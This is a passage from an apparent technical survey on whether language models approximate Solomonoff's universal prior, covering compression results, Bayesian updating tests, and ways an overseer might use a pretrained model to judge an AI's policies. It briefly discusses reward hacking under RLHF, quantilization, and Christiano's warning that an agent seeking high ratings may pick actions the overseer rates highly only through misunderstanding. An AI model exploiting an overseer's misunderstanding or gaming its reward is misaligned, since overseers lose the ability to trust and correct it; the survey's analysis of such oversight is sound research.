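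The clearest failure came when networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols were tested on sequences of 1,024. Context Tree Weighting works equally well at any length, but the LSTMs became somewhat worse and the Transformers broke down, including the one that had matched the exact predictor at the original length. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is how these Transformers represented positions, since their training included none beyond 256. In the 2023 experiments with swapped coins, where the Transformers represented positions differently, every architecture also got worse on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, but less sharply.

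This failure shows that matching a Bayesian mixture on familiar data does not guarantee matching it on unfamiliar data. Training constrains a network's predictions only on the kinds of sequence in the training data, and elsewhere they depend on the architecture. The failure occurred in small networks with one particular design, so it does not show that today's language models fail in the same way. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much of large models' success on new tasks comes from the architecture and how much comes from very broad training data, which makes most tasks familiar.

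### Random networks in place of random programs

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, repeated and extended the transfer experiments with a different source of data. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn, but passing it through an LSTM with random weights produces output with some regularities, such as recurring characters. Bloem generated training data this way, using a new random LSTM for each batch and feeding some of the outputs through further LSTMs to add more structure. A Transformer then learned to predict the results in sequences of 512 characters.

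Without any further training, the Transformer predicted all six of the simple test datasets better than chance, which is 8 bits per character. On some datasets it also beat Markov models that estimated the frequencies of short character sequences from the same context, but on others it did not, even though better predictions were possible. Larger Transformers did better. Bloem also found that a model pretrained this way learned faster and generalised better when it was then trained on real data, including ordinary language and code. These results support the idea that many kinds of data share patterns that a network can learn before it sees any of that data.

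Bloem also offers a theoretical link to the universal prior. With some probability $p$, a random LSTM carries out exactly one step of a universal Turing machine. This probability is positive because small changes to a suitable set of weights leave the network's behaviour the same. Passing data through $k$ random LSTMs can then imitate $k$ steps of any program, with probability of about $p^k$. The data distribution therefore gives every output of a $k$-step program at least about $p^k$ times its probability under a universal machine with the same time limit.

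However, $p^k$ shrinks very fast. If one LSTM in a million did the right thing, which is surely optimistic, a program of 1,000 steps would carry a penalty of about 20,000 bits. A whole training sequence of 512 characters takes only 4,096 bits uncompressed, so the guarantee would be empty at that length. As Bloem acknowledges, the penalty also grows without limit as programs run longer, so the result does not extend to the full universal prior. The Transformer's success on real data must have a more ordinary explanation. Bloem mentions one possible explanation, which is that characters common at the start of a string tend to be common at the end, whatever produced the string.

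## Do large language models predict like a universal prior?

Developers train language models on human writing and code, not on the output of random programs, so the experiments with small networks leave open how close these models come to Solomonoff's predictor. The idea that they approximate it combines three claims. The weakest is that they are good general-purpose compressors, meaning they predict many kinds of data well. A stronger claim is that they are approximately Bayesian, learning from their context as a mixture of hypotheses would. The strongest is that they weight those hypotheses by program length, as Solomonoff's prior does.

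The claim about compression has good support for text and less consistent support for other data. Researchers have found that language models depart systematically from Bayesian updating, though it isn't clear how much this matters. Nobody has shown that the models weight hypotheses by program length, and the largest attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

### How a predictor compresses a file

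Arithmetic coding turns a sequence into a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string AIXI. Suppose a predictor assigns the first letter probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.30 for I and 0.25 for X. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths and keeps the piece for A, from 0 to 0.45. If the predictor then gives I a probability of 0.6, the encoder keeps a piece 0.6 times as long, from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the interval to 0.322–0.341. The encoder then outputs enough binary digits to identify a number in that interval, in this case 0101010, which is 7 bits compared with 32 for plain text.

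The length of the final interval is the probability of the whole string, about 0.019, so the log loss is about 5.7 bits. Better predictions leave a longer interval, which takes fewer digits to locate. To decode the file, the receiver needs an exact copy of the predictor. The receiver runs it, checks which piece contains the number, reads off the letter and repeats.

The conversion also works in reverse. If a compressor turns $x$ into $\ell(x)$ bits, one can treat $2^{-\ell(x)}$ as its probability for $x$. Even gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, therefore has an implied prior, although the text Delétang and colleagues generated from it was gibberish.

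### Compressing images and speech with a text model

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters trained on web pages, books and code. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. Because Chinchilla accepts only text, they converted each pixel or sound sample into a character and separately stored the one bit that did not fit. They split the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, without counting the size of the compressor.

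| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its developers had trained it on neither kind of data. (The paper's abstract gives figures of 43.4% and 16.4%, which are lower than those in its results table.) The standard programs do better when they can work on whole files, especially on text, but Chinchilla still outperformed them.

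The small Transformer compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so training on text is not enough by itself to produce a general compressor. Chinchilla compressed better as it got further into each chunk. Its weights were fixed, so it must have picked up the statistics of the data from context, as the meta-training theorem would lead us to expect from a network trained on many sources.

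Later work suggests that the result for speech does not extend to most audio. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applies the same method to a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compresses nearly all of them better than the language model does. FLAC shrinks 8-bit recordings of birds about sixfold, and the language model only about fourfold. The language model does clearly better on short clips of spoken digits and slightly better on one commercial sound library, both at 8 bits per sample, the low resolution that Delétang and colleagues used. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters helps little at best and often makes compression worse.

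Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, tested whether much smaller models could also be general compressors. They trained Transformers of up to 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these, then tested them on a gigabyte of each from new sources. Even with the parameters counted in the compressed size, the best models reduced speech to 48.7% of its original size (53.8% for FLAC) and text to 21.7% (28.6% for LZMA2, a stronger relative of gzip). They reduced images to 28.5%, compared with 42.6% for PNG and 26.0% for JPEG-XL, a newer format. Contrary to the paper's abstract, the models therefore did not beat JPEG-XL.

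These successes all depended on training on the right type of data. Models that had seen no images, for instance, failed to beat the standard programs on images. Adding other types of data did not help much, since models trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than models trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus 82.5 gigabytes of images or audio. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues saw no universal compression emerge, but they limit that conclusion to models of the size they studied. Chinchilla has 3,500 times as many parameters as their largest model and was trained on different data, so we can't tell from the comparison whether its size or its data made it more general.

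### Should the parameters count?

If Alice sends Bob a file compressed with a model, Bob also needs the model to decompress it. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which brings the total for one gigabyte of images to 14,048% of the original size. Without counting the parameters, Chinchilla saves 13.7 percentage points of the original size compared with PNG, so Alice would have to send about a terabyte of images before the savings made up for the size of the model. Compression contests usually have rules to prevent this kind of hidden overhead. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), for example, required decompressors of at most one megabyte.

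An overseer who judges policies by a model's predictions already has the model, so the relevant figures are those that don't count its parameters. But these figures cannot show that the model learned short explanations for the data, because 140 gigabytes of parameters can hold an enormous amount of specific detail.

For comparison, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used a compressor by Fabrice Bellard, a Transformer that starts with random weights and learns from the file while compressing it. The receiver can repeat the learning, so besides the compressed file, Alice needs to send only the code for the network and its training. The compressor reduced text to 20.4%, images to 28.1% and speech to 50.9% of their original size, about as good as the pretrained models. A fairly short program, made up of a network and a learning rule, can therefore find much of the structure in a gigabyte of data.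 This is closer to what Solomonoff had in mind, but it applies to neural networks that learn as they go, not to the fixed predictions of a pretrained language model.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

A model can compress well without updating coherently. One way to check its updating uses exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian who regards the data as exchangeable may change its probability of heads after the next toss, but cannot expect the change to go in a particular direction. In symbols,

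$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(x_{t+1}=a\mid x_{<t},x_t)\,\big|\,x_{<t}\big]=p(x_t=a\mid x_{<t}),$$

where the average is over the next symbol $x_t$, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities. This is called the martingale property.

After the coin of unknown bias lands heads once, the Bayesian probability of another head is 2/3. If the next toss is a head, the probability rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, it falls to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before the toss. A predictor that started at 2/3 but whose updated probabilities averaged 0.7 would violate the property.

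Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to leading language models of the time in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply in their 2026 review that these violations reflect the amortization gap, since the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from an ideally trained network.

The reply is correct, but it makes the theory less informative about any particular model, because any departure from Bayesian behaviour can count as part of the gap. Nobody can measure that gap for human text.

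Another possible explanation is that the models have learned that order nearly always matters in human text. The martingale property in this form holds only for a Bayesian who is sure that order does not matter. Even a list of coin tosses on a web page may be made up, and people who invent such lists tend to switch between heads and tails too often. An ideal Bayesian trained on the web would give some weight to this possibility and would therefore fail the test. So a violation shows that the model is not treating the data as exchangeable, which may be an error or a reasonable inference from its training.

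### An argument that language models approximate Solomonoff

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue directly for the strongest claim, which is that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) approximates his method of prediction. Their argument has four steps.

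1. Take a trained model and any text $x$. Arithmetic coding with the model turns $x$ into a short code $e(x)$.
2. Combine $e(x)$ with the number of decoding steps and a random seed $s$. The result is a program that first prints $x$ and then uses the seed to sample a continuation from the model.
3. The output of this program begins with $x$, so the program is one of those that Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ counts. Let $\bar f(x,s)$ be the program, written so that a universal machine can tell where it ends. Adding up the weights for all seeds gives
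$$\bar M(x)=\sum_s 2^{-\ell(\bar f(x,s))}\le M(x).$$
4. Training reduces the log loss, which shortens $e(x)$ and raises $\bar M(x)$ towards $M(x)$.

Wan and Mei also show that the next-token probabilities implied by $\bar M$ are approximately the model's own multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes this factor.

But the construction works for any computable predictor, including very bad ones. One such predictor always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. Its code for the first million digits of pi is about 3.3 million bits long, so its $\bar M$ is around $2^{-3{,}300{,}000}$. A program of a few thousand bits can print all these digits, so $M$ is larger by a factor about a million digits long. Solomonoff's predictor would soon give each correct digit a probability close to 1, while the bad predictor would still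 give it 1/10. Yet the bad predictor's $\bar M$ is a valid lower bound on $M$, and it matches that predictor's probabilities just as Wan and Mei describe.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the general version of this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A rising lower bound on $M$ does not show that the programs it leaves out have little weight. They point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that $\bar M$ is close to $M$, which is the main thing the argument needed to establish.

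Another weakness is that Wan and Mei leave the model's weights out of the program's length by building them into the universal machine. The mathematics allows this, but it makes the result relative to a machine designed around the model. On an ordinary machine, each of these programs would have to contain the weights, which would add about 112 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters. Shorter programs with different predictions could then easily outweigh them in the prior.

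Wan and Mei also tested how the choice of examples in a prompt affects text classification by four small models. Prompts containing the examples that were hardest for a model did better than prompts containing the easiest ones, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This may be useful for writing prompts, but it is weak evidence about Solomonoff's prior, because almost any learner gains more from examples it does not already handle well.

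### What log loss rewards

Zenil and colleagues argue that training a language model does not favour short programs as such. Log loss does not depend on program length, and the model that minimises it reproduces the distribution of the training data. If developers filter the data or repeat some of it, the best model reproduces the altered distribution.

This fits the meta-training theorem, in which each source's weight is its frequency in training. A source that takes 10 bits to describe gets the same weight as one that takes 1,000 bits if both appear equally often in the data. The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs could learn to favour short programs because those were more common in the training data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff's method, and deny only that minimising log loss guarantees it.

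Language models might still favour simple hypotheses because people do. Human writing surely contains more lists of even numbers than lists generated by obscure recurrences. But how closely the frequencies in human writing follow $2^{-\ell}$ is an empirical question, and ordinary compression results cannot settle it. A program like gzip shrinks files by finding repeated strings, without searching for the process that generated the data. It can compress the digits of pi only because they use just ten characters. When a language model compresses images better than gzip, it may just be better at finding the same sort of regularity.

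An experiment by Zenil and colleagues distinguishes compressing a sequence well from finding the program that generated it. They took 48 binary sequences generated by simple rules, gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each, and had them predict the next 64. Context Tree Weighting had a far lower log loss on the next bit than a small Transformer trained on those 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89), but its predictions of the continuation were no more accurate (53.8% against 54.4%). Predictors that searched a list of 11,250 candidate rules did better, as expected, since the correct rule was on the list.

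Giving equal weight to all the rules that fit the data gave an accuracy of 74.8%, while weighting them by program length gave only 65.4%. The researchers had balanced the sequences across four families of rules instead of drawing them in proportion to $2^{-\ell}$, so there was no reason for length weighting to help. A preference for short programs improves predictions only to the extent that short programs are more common.

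### Testing 26 models on 177,591 small programs

Zenil and colleagues also tried to measure program-length weighting in real language models, using results from their companion study. They replaced Solomonoff's prior with a small imitation that they could compute exactly. It covers 177,591 programs that print endless sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Each digit that a program specifies adds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, to its length, and stating the program's type adds a few more bits. A program's prior weight is proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its total length.

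| Type of program | Number | Length in bits | Prior weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one digit | 3 | 3.58 | 10% |
| Repeats a block of two | 9 | 6.17 | 1.7% |
| Repeats a block of three to five | 351 | 8.34 to 12.25 | 0.38% to 0.025% |
| Calculates each digit from the previous one | 81 | 9.34 | 0.19% |
| Calculates each digit from the previous two | 177,147 | 20.43 | 0.00009% |

The 26 models had public weights and between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. They came from five families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and included both base models and versions with further training. Each model read a string of digits and gave probabilities for the next token. The researchers kept only the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and rescaled them to sum to one.

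The main test compares the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts from how often each digit has appeared, regardless of order. It uses the three-digit version of the formula $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ for coins with extreme biases. If a Bayesian mixture gives the KT code a weight of 0.10, the usual regret bound guarantees that the mixture's total log loss never exceeds the KT code's by more than $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits. Zenil and colleagues built such a mixture from their programs and the KT code, and its loss exceeded the KT code's by at most 3.316 bits.

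All 26 language models exceeded the bound. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the KT code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. A predictor that always gives each digit a probability of 1/3 loses 38 bits over 24 digits, and the KT code always loses at least 5.6, so uniform guessing can be at most about 32 bits behind. The median model did worse than that, so on at least one sequence it must have put too much probability on the wrong digits, presumably because it extrapolated a pattern that did not continue.

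If a mixture gave the KT code a smaller weight, its shortfall would also exceed 3.32 bits but would eventually stop growing. Zenil and colleagues therefore followed six models for 256 digits. In the three that had been closest to the bound, the shortfall levelled off, staying within 6.7–8.3, 7.2–7.7 and 12.0–13.1 bits from the 96th digit onwards. A mixture that gave the KT code a weight between about $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-13}$ would behave the same way. In the other three, the shortfall kept growing, roughly in proportion to $n^{0.26}$ to $n^{0.59}$ after $n$ digits. This growth is slower than linear, so the average extra loss per digit was still falling.

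### What the shortfalls mean

The 3.32-bit bound comes from the choice to give the KT code a weight of 0.10, not from Solomonoff's predictor itself. Solomonoff's predictor also includes the KT code, but with a weight that depends on the length of the programs that implement it. If the shortest such program took 50 bits, the guarantee would be about 50 bits, and the median model's 36.5-bit shortfall would fall within it. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a looser bound like this. The three models whose shortfall kept growing are better evidence against universality, though 256 digits are too few to rule out that the shortfall levels off later.

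The test also provides little evidence about program length, because it mainly measures caution about sequences that fit no pattern. Zenil and colleagues trained a neural network on their own class of programs, and it finished 112.4 bits behind the KT code and was still losing 5.1 more bits per digit. Yet by the meta-training theorem, a network trained this way should approach the exact mixture over those programs. That mixture gives zero probability to anything the programs cannot print, so without the KT code it would have an infinite loss on a random sequence.

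Zenil and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever the weights. They ran the test 91 times, using several sets of sequences for each model, and rejected the hypothesis in 80 cases. In the other 11, the measurements were too noisy to decide. The rejections are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because all the programs are deterministic, so a model fails if it gives any non-negligible probability to a sequence that none of them prints. Solomonoff's own predictor would fail for the same reason. Zenil and colleagues nearly concede this when they note that any model not confined to these programs must fail.

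The most direct test of program length's effect measured how a model's losses rise with the length of the program that generated the data. Zenil and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means that losses follow program length as they do in the exact mixture, and 1 means that they resemble those of the KT code, which ignores program length. The Qwen3.5 models' scores fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, which would suggest that larger models come closer to Solomonoff induction. But the Gemma models' scores rose from 0.70 at 2 billion parameters to 1.63 at 31 billion.

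Neither trend is reliable. When the researchers put a space after each digit, most of the improvement in the Qwen models disappeared, and one Gemma model's score fell from 2.47 to −1.74. Outside the Gemma family, the scores also closely tracked the probability a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which the rescaling discards. In one model, this probability was as high as 83%. Two families had scores near 0 in every version tested, from 0.06 to 0.20, and further training after the base model hardly changed them. That might be a sign of program-length weighting, but the results depend so much on digit formatting that it is hard to draw a conclusion either way.

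All these tests are limited by their choice of data. Language models learn from web pages, books and code, where a string of bare digits at the start of a document is more likely to be a serial number or part of a table than the output of a two-step recurrence. So a good Bayesian with a prior based on human text would not assign the same weights as Zenil and colleagues. The tests also leave out the most capable systems. Zenil and colleagues say that frontier systems such as Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical language models, and suggest that they are better candidates for this kind of reasoning.

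Repeating the same request to the same model often produced slightly different probabilities, because servers process requests in batches. An overseer who wants a fixed prior would have to run the model in a way that avoids this, or average over many requests. Different models also disagreed. When Zenil and colleagues estimated the weights that each model implicitly gave to the programs, the correlation between two models was only about 0.2, and it was no higher for models from the same family. If the weights for such simple hypotheses vary this much, two overseers who pick different models may get quite different priors.

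## How would a pretrained model be used to approve a policy?

How much the disagreement between models matters depends on how an overseer uses a model. The overseer could use it to predict what would happen under a policy, and judge separately how good each outcome would be. They could also use it to predict their own verdict on the policy, or use it as a baseline for ordinary behaviour and approve only policies that stay close to that baseline.

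In the table, $m$ is the pretrained model, $c$ is the text in its context, and $\pi$ is the policy.

| Use of the model | Formula | Inputs | Output | What it assumes about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting outcomes | $\sum_o m(o\mid c,\pi)\,U(o)$ | A policy and a utility $U(o)$ for each outcome $o$ | The policy's expected value | Its probabilities are good enough to act on, even for policies nobody has tried |
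| Forecasting the verdict | $\sum_v v\;m(v\mid c,\pi)$ | A policy and a description of how the overseer would judge it | The expected rating $v$ | It predicts the overseer accurately |
| Supplying reference behaviour | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,m)$ | A score $R$ and a penalty strength $\beta$ | A policy that scores well and stays close to $m$ | Its ordinary behaviour is acceptable |

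The model itself serves as the standpoint for judging policies only when it forecasts outcomes. When it forecasts verdicts, it predicts what the overseer would think, so the standpoint is still the overseer's. Reference behaviour requires a distribution over what agents do, which differs from a prior over worlds.

### Forecasting outcomes

An overseer would go through five steps:

1. Fix the model and its context. The weights, settings and prompt must be the same for every policy, and the prompt must leave out whatever the policy is supposed to respond to. In Omega's game, it would explain the rules but not reveal how the coin landed.
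2. Describe the policy.
3. Get the model's probability for each outcome if the agent follows that policy.
4. Multiply each probability by the outcome's utility and add up the results.
5. Do the same for the alternatives, and approve the policy with the highest total.

The second step is hard because a policy covers every situation the agent might meet, and nobody can write that out in full. Demski suggests in *Policy Alignment* that the AI should work with compact representations of its policy, but concedes that even a short computer program can be too hard for humans to understand.

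If the policy is a program, the overseer can skip the description and simulate it instead. The policy picks an action, the model generates the world's response, and the two alternate for a set number of rounds. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, writes the probability of a whole history as

$$P(a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots)=\pi(a_1)\,m(e_1\mid a_1)\times\pi(a_2\mid a_1e_1)\,m(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\times\cdots,$$

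where $a_1$ is the first action, $e_1$ is the response to it, and so on. The average utility over many simulated histories is an estimate of the policy's expected value. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several systems that use language models as simulators in this way, mostly to help software agents plan their next steps on websites. The developers of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model specifically to predict how command lines, search engines and software projects respond to an agent.

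The coin example shows how the verdict depends on the model's numbers. Let $q$ be the model's probability of tails, the branch on which the agent pays. In dollars, the policy of paying is worth

$$-100q+10{,}000(1-q)=10{,}000-10{,}100q,$$

and refusing is worth nothing. The overseer therefore approves paying only if $q$ is below 100/101, or about 0.990. At 0.5 the policy is worth $4,950, and even at 0.9 it is worth $910, so the model could be badly wrong about the coin without changing the verdict. But an estimate of 0.995 makes the policy worth −$49.50 and reverses it.

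The threshold depends on the stakes. If Omega paid only $150 on heads, paying would be worthwhile only for $q$ below 0.6, and a fairly ordinary error could change the decision. Errors near a threshold are also hard to detect from prediction quality. With the original payoffs, if the true probability of tails were 0.985, paying would have an expected value of $51.50. A model that assigned tails a probability of 0.995 would lead to the wrong decision, but its extra log loss would be less than 0.01 bits per toss.

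A model might well assign probability 0.995 to the coin landing on the side that leads Omega to ask for $100, even if it would otherwise assign 0.5. The policy specifies what to do when Omega asks, and a writer who sets up such a request usually includes it later in the story. Conditioning on the policy's description may therefore raise the model's probability that the request occurs.

The overseer can ask the model for a probability or have it make decisions that reveal one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares these two methods. For an agent that maximises expected utility, being told to act whenever an event's probability exceeds 33% is equivalent to being told that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or to being offered a bet at 2:1 odds. In Omega's game, the overseer could ask for $q$ and then offer a bet at 100 to 1. If the two answers conflict,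 there is no single $q$ to put into the formula.

It also seems sensible to take only the probability from the model and do the arithmetic elsewhere. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses separate prompts for stating a belief and for making a decision. In one example, the choice is between paying 50 for certain and running a 20% risk of losing 300. Once the model has supplied the 20%, a calculator can work out that the risk has an expected loss of 60, so paying 50 is better.

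No published system appears to implement the whole procedure. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu et al., 2024) comes closest. It helps with decisions such as which crop a farmer should plant. A language model lists the unknown factors that matter and rates the possible values of each from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The system converts these ratings to probabilities, treating the factors as independent. The model then ranks combinations of actions and circumstances by how well they serve the user's goal. The system fits a utility function to these rankings and picks the action with the highest expected utility. On farming and investment decisions, this method was up to 40% more accurate than other ways of prompting the same models.

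However, DeLLMa chooses single actions after updating on the information in the prompt, so it does not judge policies from a fixed prior. It also assigns the same probabilities to states of the world whatever the action, so it could not treat Omega's prediction as depending on the agent's choice.

Researchers have begun to test the forecasting step on policies in the everyday sense. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) gives language models the text of five policy changes to Weibo's crowdsourced fact-checking system, with data from before each change, and asks whether various kinds of activity will rise, fall or stay stable. Twelve people familiar with the system answer the same 40 questions. The correct answers depend on a statistical estimate of what would have happened without each change, which nobody could observe directly.

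An overseer who uses forecasts to choose policies would have a similar problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that one can check a conditional forecast only for the action someone takes. If the model wrongly predicts that a good policy will end badly, the overseer rejects the policy and never learns of the mistake.

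### Forecasting the overseer's verdict

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the agent contains a language system that can assign probabilities to sentences, the question can be written in plain words, such as "What rating from 0 to 1 would the overseer give this action after a few hours of thought?" An overseer could ask the same question about whole policies.

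Using a model to approve a policy is closer to Demski's proposal than using it to forecast outcomes. A person's verdict already combines beliefs with values, so nobody has to separate them. The overseer also doesn't actually have to rate anything, so the imagined overseer can have far more time and help than the real one.

The result depends on how the overseer would assign ratings. In Christiano's example, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the AI crosses. The AI waits if the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, waiting gets 0.995 and a collapse gets 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now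 lower than the rating for waiting.

The imagined overseer's knowledge matters just as much. Someone who has heard that the coin landed tails may well disapprove of giving Omega $100, so the model has to be asked what verdict the overseer would give before the toss. Even a perfect forecast of that verdict includes the overseer's mistakes. Christiano warns that an agent searching for high ratings may find actions that the overseer rates highly only because the overseer misunderstands them. This danger presumably grows with the number of policies the agent considers.

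### Staying close to the model's behaviour

Chatbot developers already use models as a source of reference behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to earn a high score from a second model that imitates human preferences, and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this objective, which is the one in the last row of the table. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, gives the solution:

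$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,m(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $x$ is a possible output, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. For example, suppose the reference model gives an action a probability of 1%, and the action scores one point more than all the others. With $\beta=1$ its probability rises to only 2.7%, but with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 99.6%. A weak penalty lets the score override the reference model almost completely.

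Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, gives a firmer guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. No action is then more than ten times as likely as in the reference distribution. So if the utility function leaves out some harm, the expected harm is at most ten times what the reference behaviour causes. If the reference model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tries, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000.

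An overseer can get nearly the same effect by drawing $n$ outputs from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be an output's rank in the reference distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the kept output's rank as $nu^{n-1}$. This density never exceeds $n$, so the expected hidden harm is at most $n$ times that of the reference model. The method came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence in the experiments of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests using a base model as the safe distribution to sample from.

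Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee assumes the effects omitted from the utility function can only make an action worse. If those effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the reference behaviour has a guarantee. If the possible harm is limited, taking the highest-scoring action may be better.

Repeated decisions are also a problem, because making an action ten times as likely at each of five decisions could make one disastrous sequence 100,000 times as likely. This is a reason to compare whole policies with a reference policy. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for a standard class of decision problems, and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy about as efficiently as ordinary optimisation would. Whether closeness to a reference model keeps rare errors under control is a separate question.

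### When the model treats an action as evidence

Forecasting outcomes has a technical problem that better calibration would not solve. A model trained on records of people acting learns what tends to follow an action when those people chose it, often for reasons the records don't show. The overseer wants to know what would follow if the AI took the action for its own reasons.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one of which contains a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the box that contains the prize and $a$ the box someone opens. They find the prize only if the two are the same, so the model's probability of a prize after the action is

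$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=P(\theta=a\mid a)=1.$$

This holds whichever box the agent opens, because in the data the expert's choice always reveals the prize's location. But an agent that does not know the location learns nothing about it by choosing. For such an agent the action is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(a)$, and the location keeps its prior probability:

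$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=P(\theta=a)=\tfrac12.$$

An overseer who used the first formula would expect both "always open box 1" and "always open box 2" to win every time, although only one box contains a prize.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. It gets worse over repeated choices, as their example with five slot machines shows. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an agent imitating the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because an expert would have been likely to choose the best machine. If it learns only from the result, the probability falls to about 8%. In the paper's three sample runs, the agent that counted its choices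 as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice, while the agent that treated them as interventions found the best one every time.

The same problem affects the shortcut of asking the model for a transcript that ends well and copying the agent's actions from it. The model would treat the good ending as evidence that the agent is in a favourable world. But choosing to condition on a good ending is itself an action, and is not evidence about which world the agent is in.

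### Correcting the delusion

Ortega and colleagues propose to correct this during training. The agent chooses actions without knowing $\theta$, and the interaction continues from those actions. At each step, an expert who knows $\theta$ reveals what they would have done, and the agent's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The agent also learns to predict the observations that follow its own actions. Because it chose those actions without knowing $\theta$, they contain no information about $\theta$ beyond what it had already seen, and the network learns not to treat them as evidence.

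To forecast outcomes, an overseer needs only the part of this training that concerns observations. Whoever chose the actions in the data must have known no more than the record shows. Suwandi's guarantees for planning with approximate predictors depend on the same condition, and Suwandi warns that recorded demonstrations may violate it.

Existing text constantly violates it, and collecting more of the same does not help. In the two-box example, even unlimited demonstrations would never show an expert opening the wrong box. Ortega and colleagues say that someone has to add assumptions about the hidden factor, and they describe how to do this within meta-training as an open problem. They also point out that the delusion disappears if the observations already reveal the hidden factor, so it should matter less for detailed transcripts than for brief ones.

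A language model can also draw on what people have written about experiments and the difference between correlation and causation. If an overseer says in the prompt that the agent does not know where the prize is, a capable model will presumably give the right answer for two boxes. It is less clear how well this works when there are many hidden factors that nobody has listed.

Simulated worlds can be used to test how well a model predicts the effects of an intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) copies a simulated world, changes something in the copy, and compares what happens there with the forecast of a model that was told about the change. In one small pilot, telling Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, about an intervention that turned a government into a republic made its forecasts much less accurate, whereas adding an empty condition made almost no difference.

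### Would a universal predictor do better?

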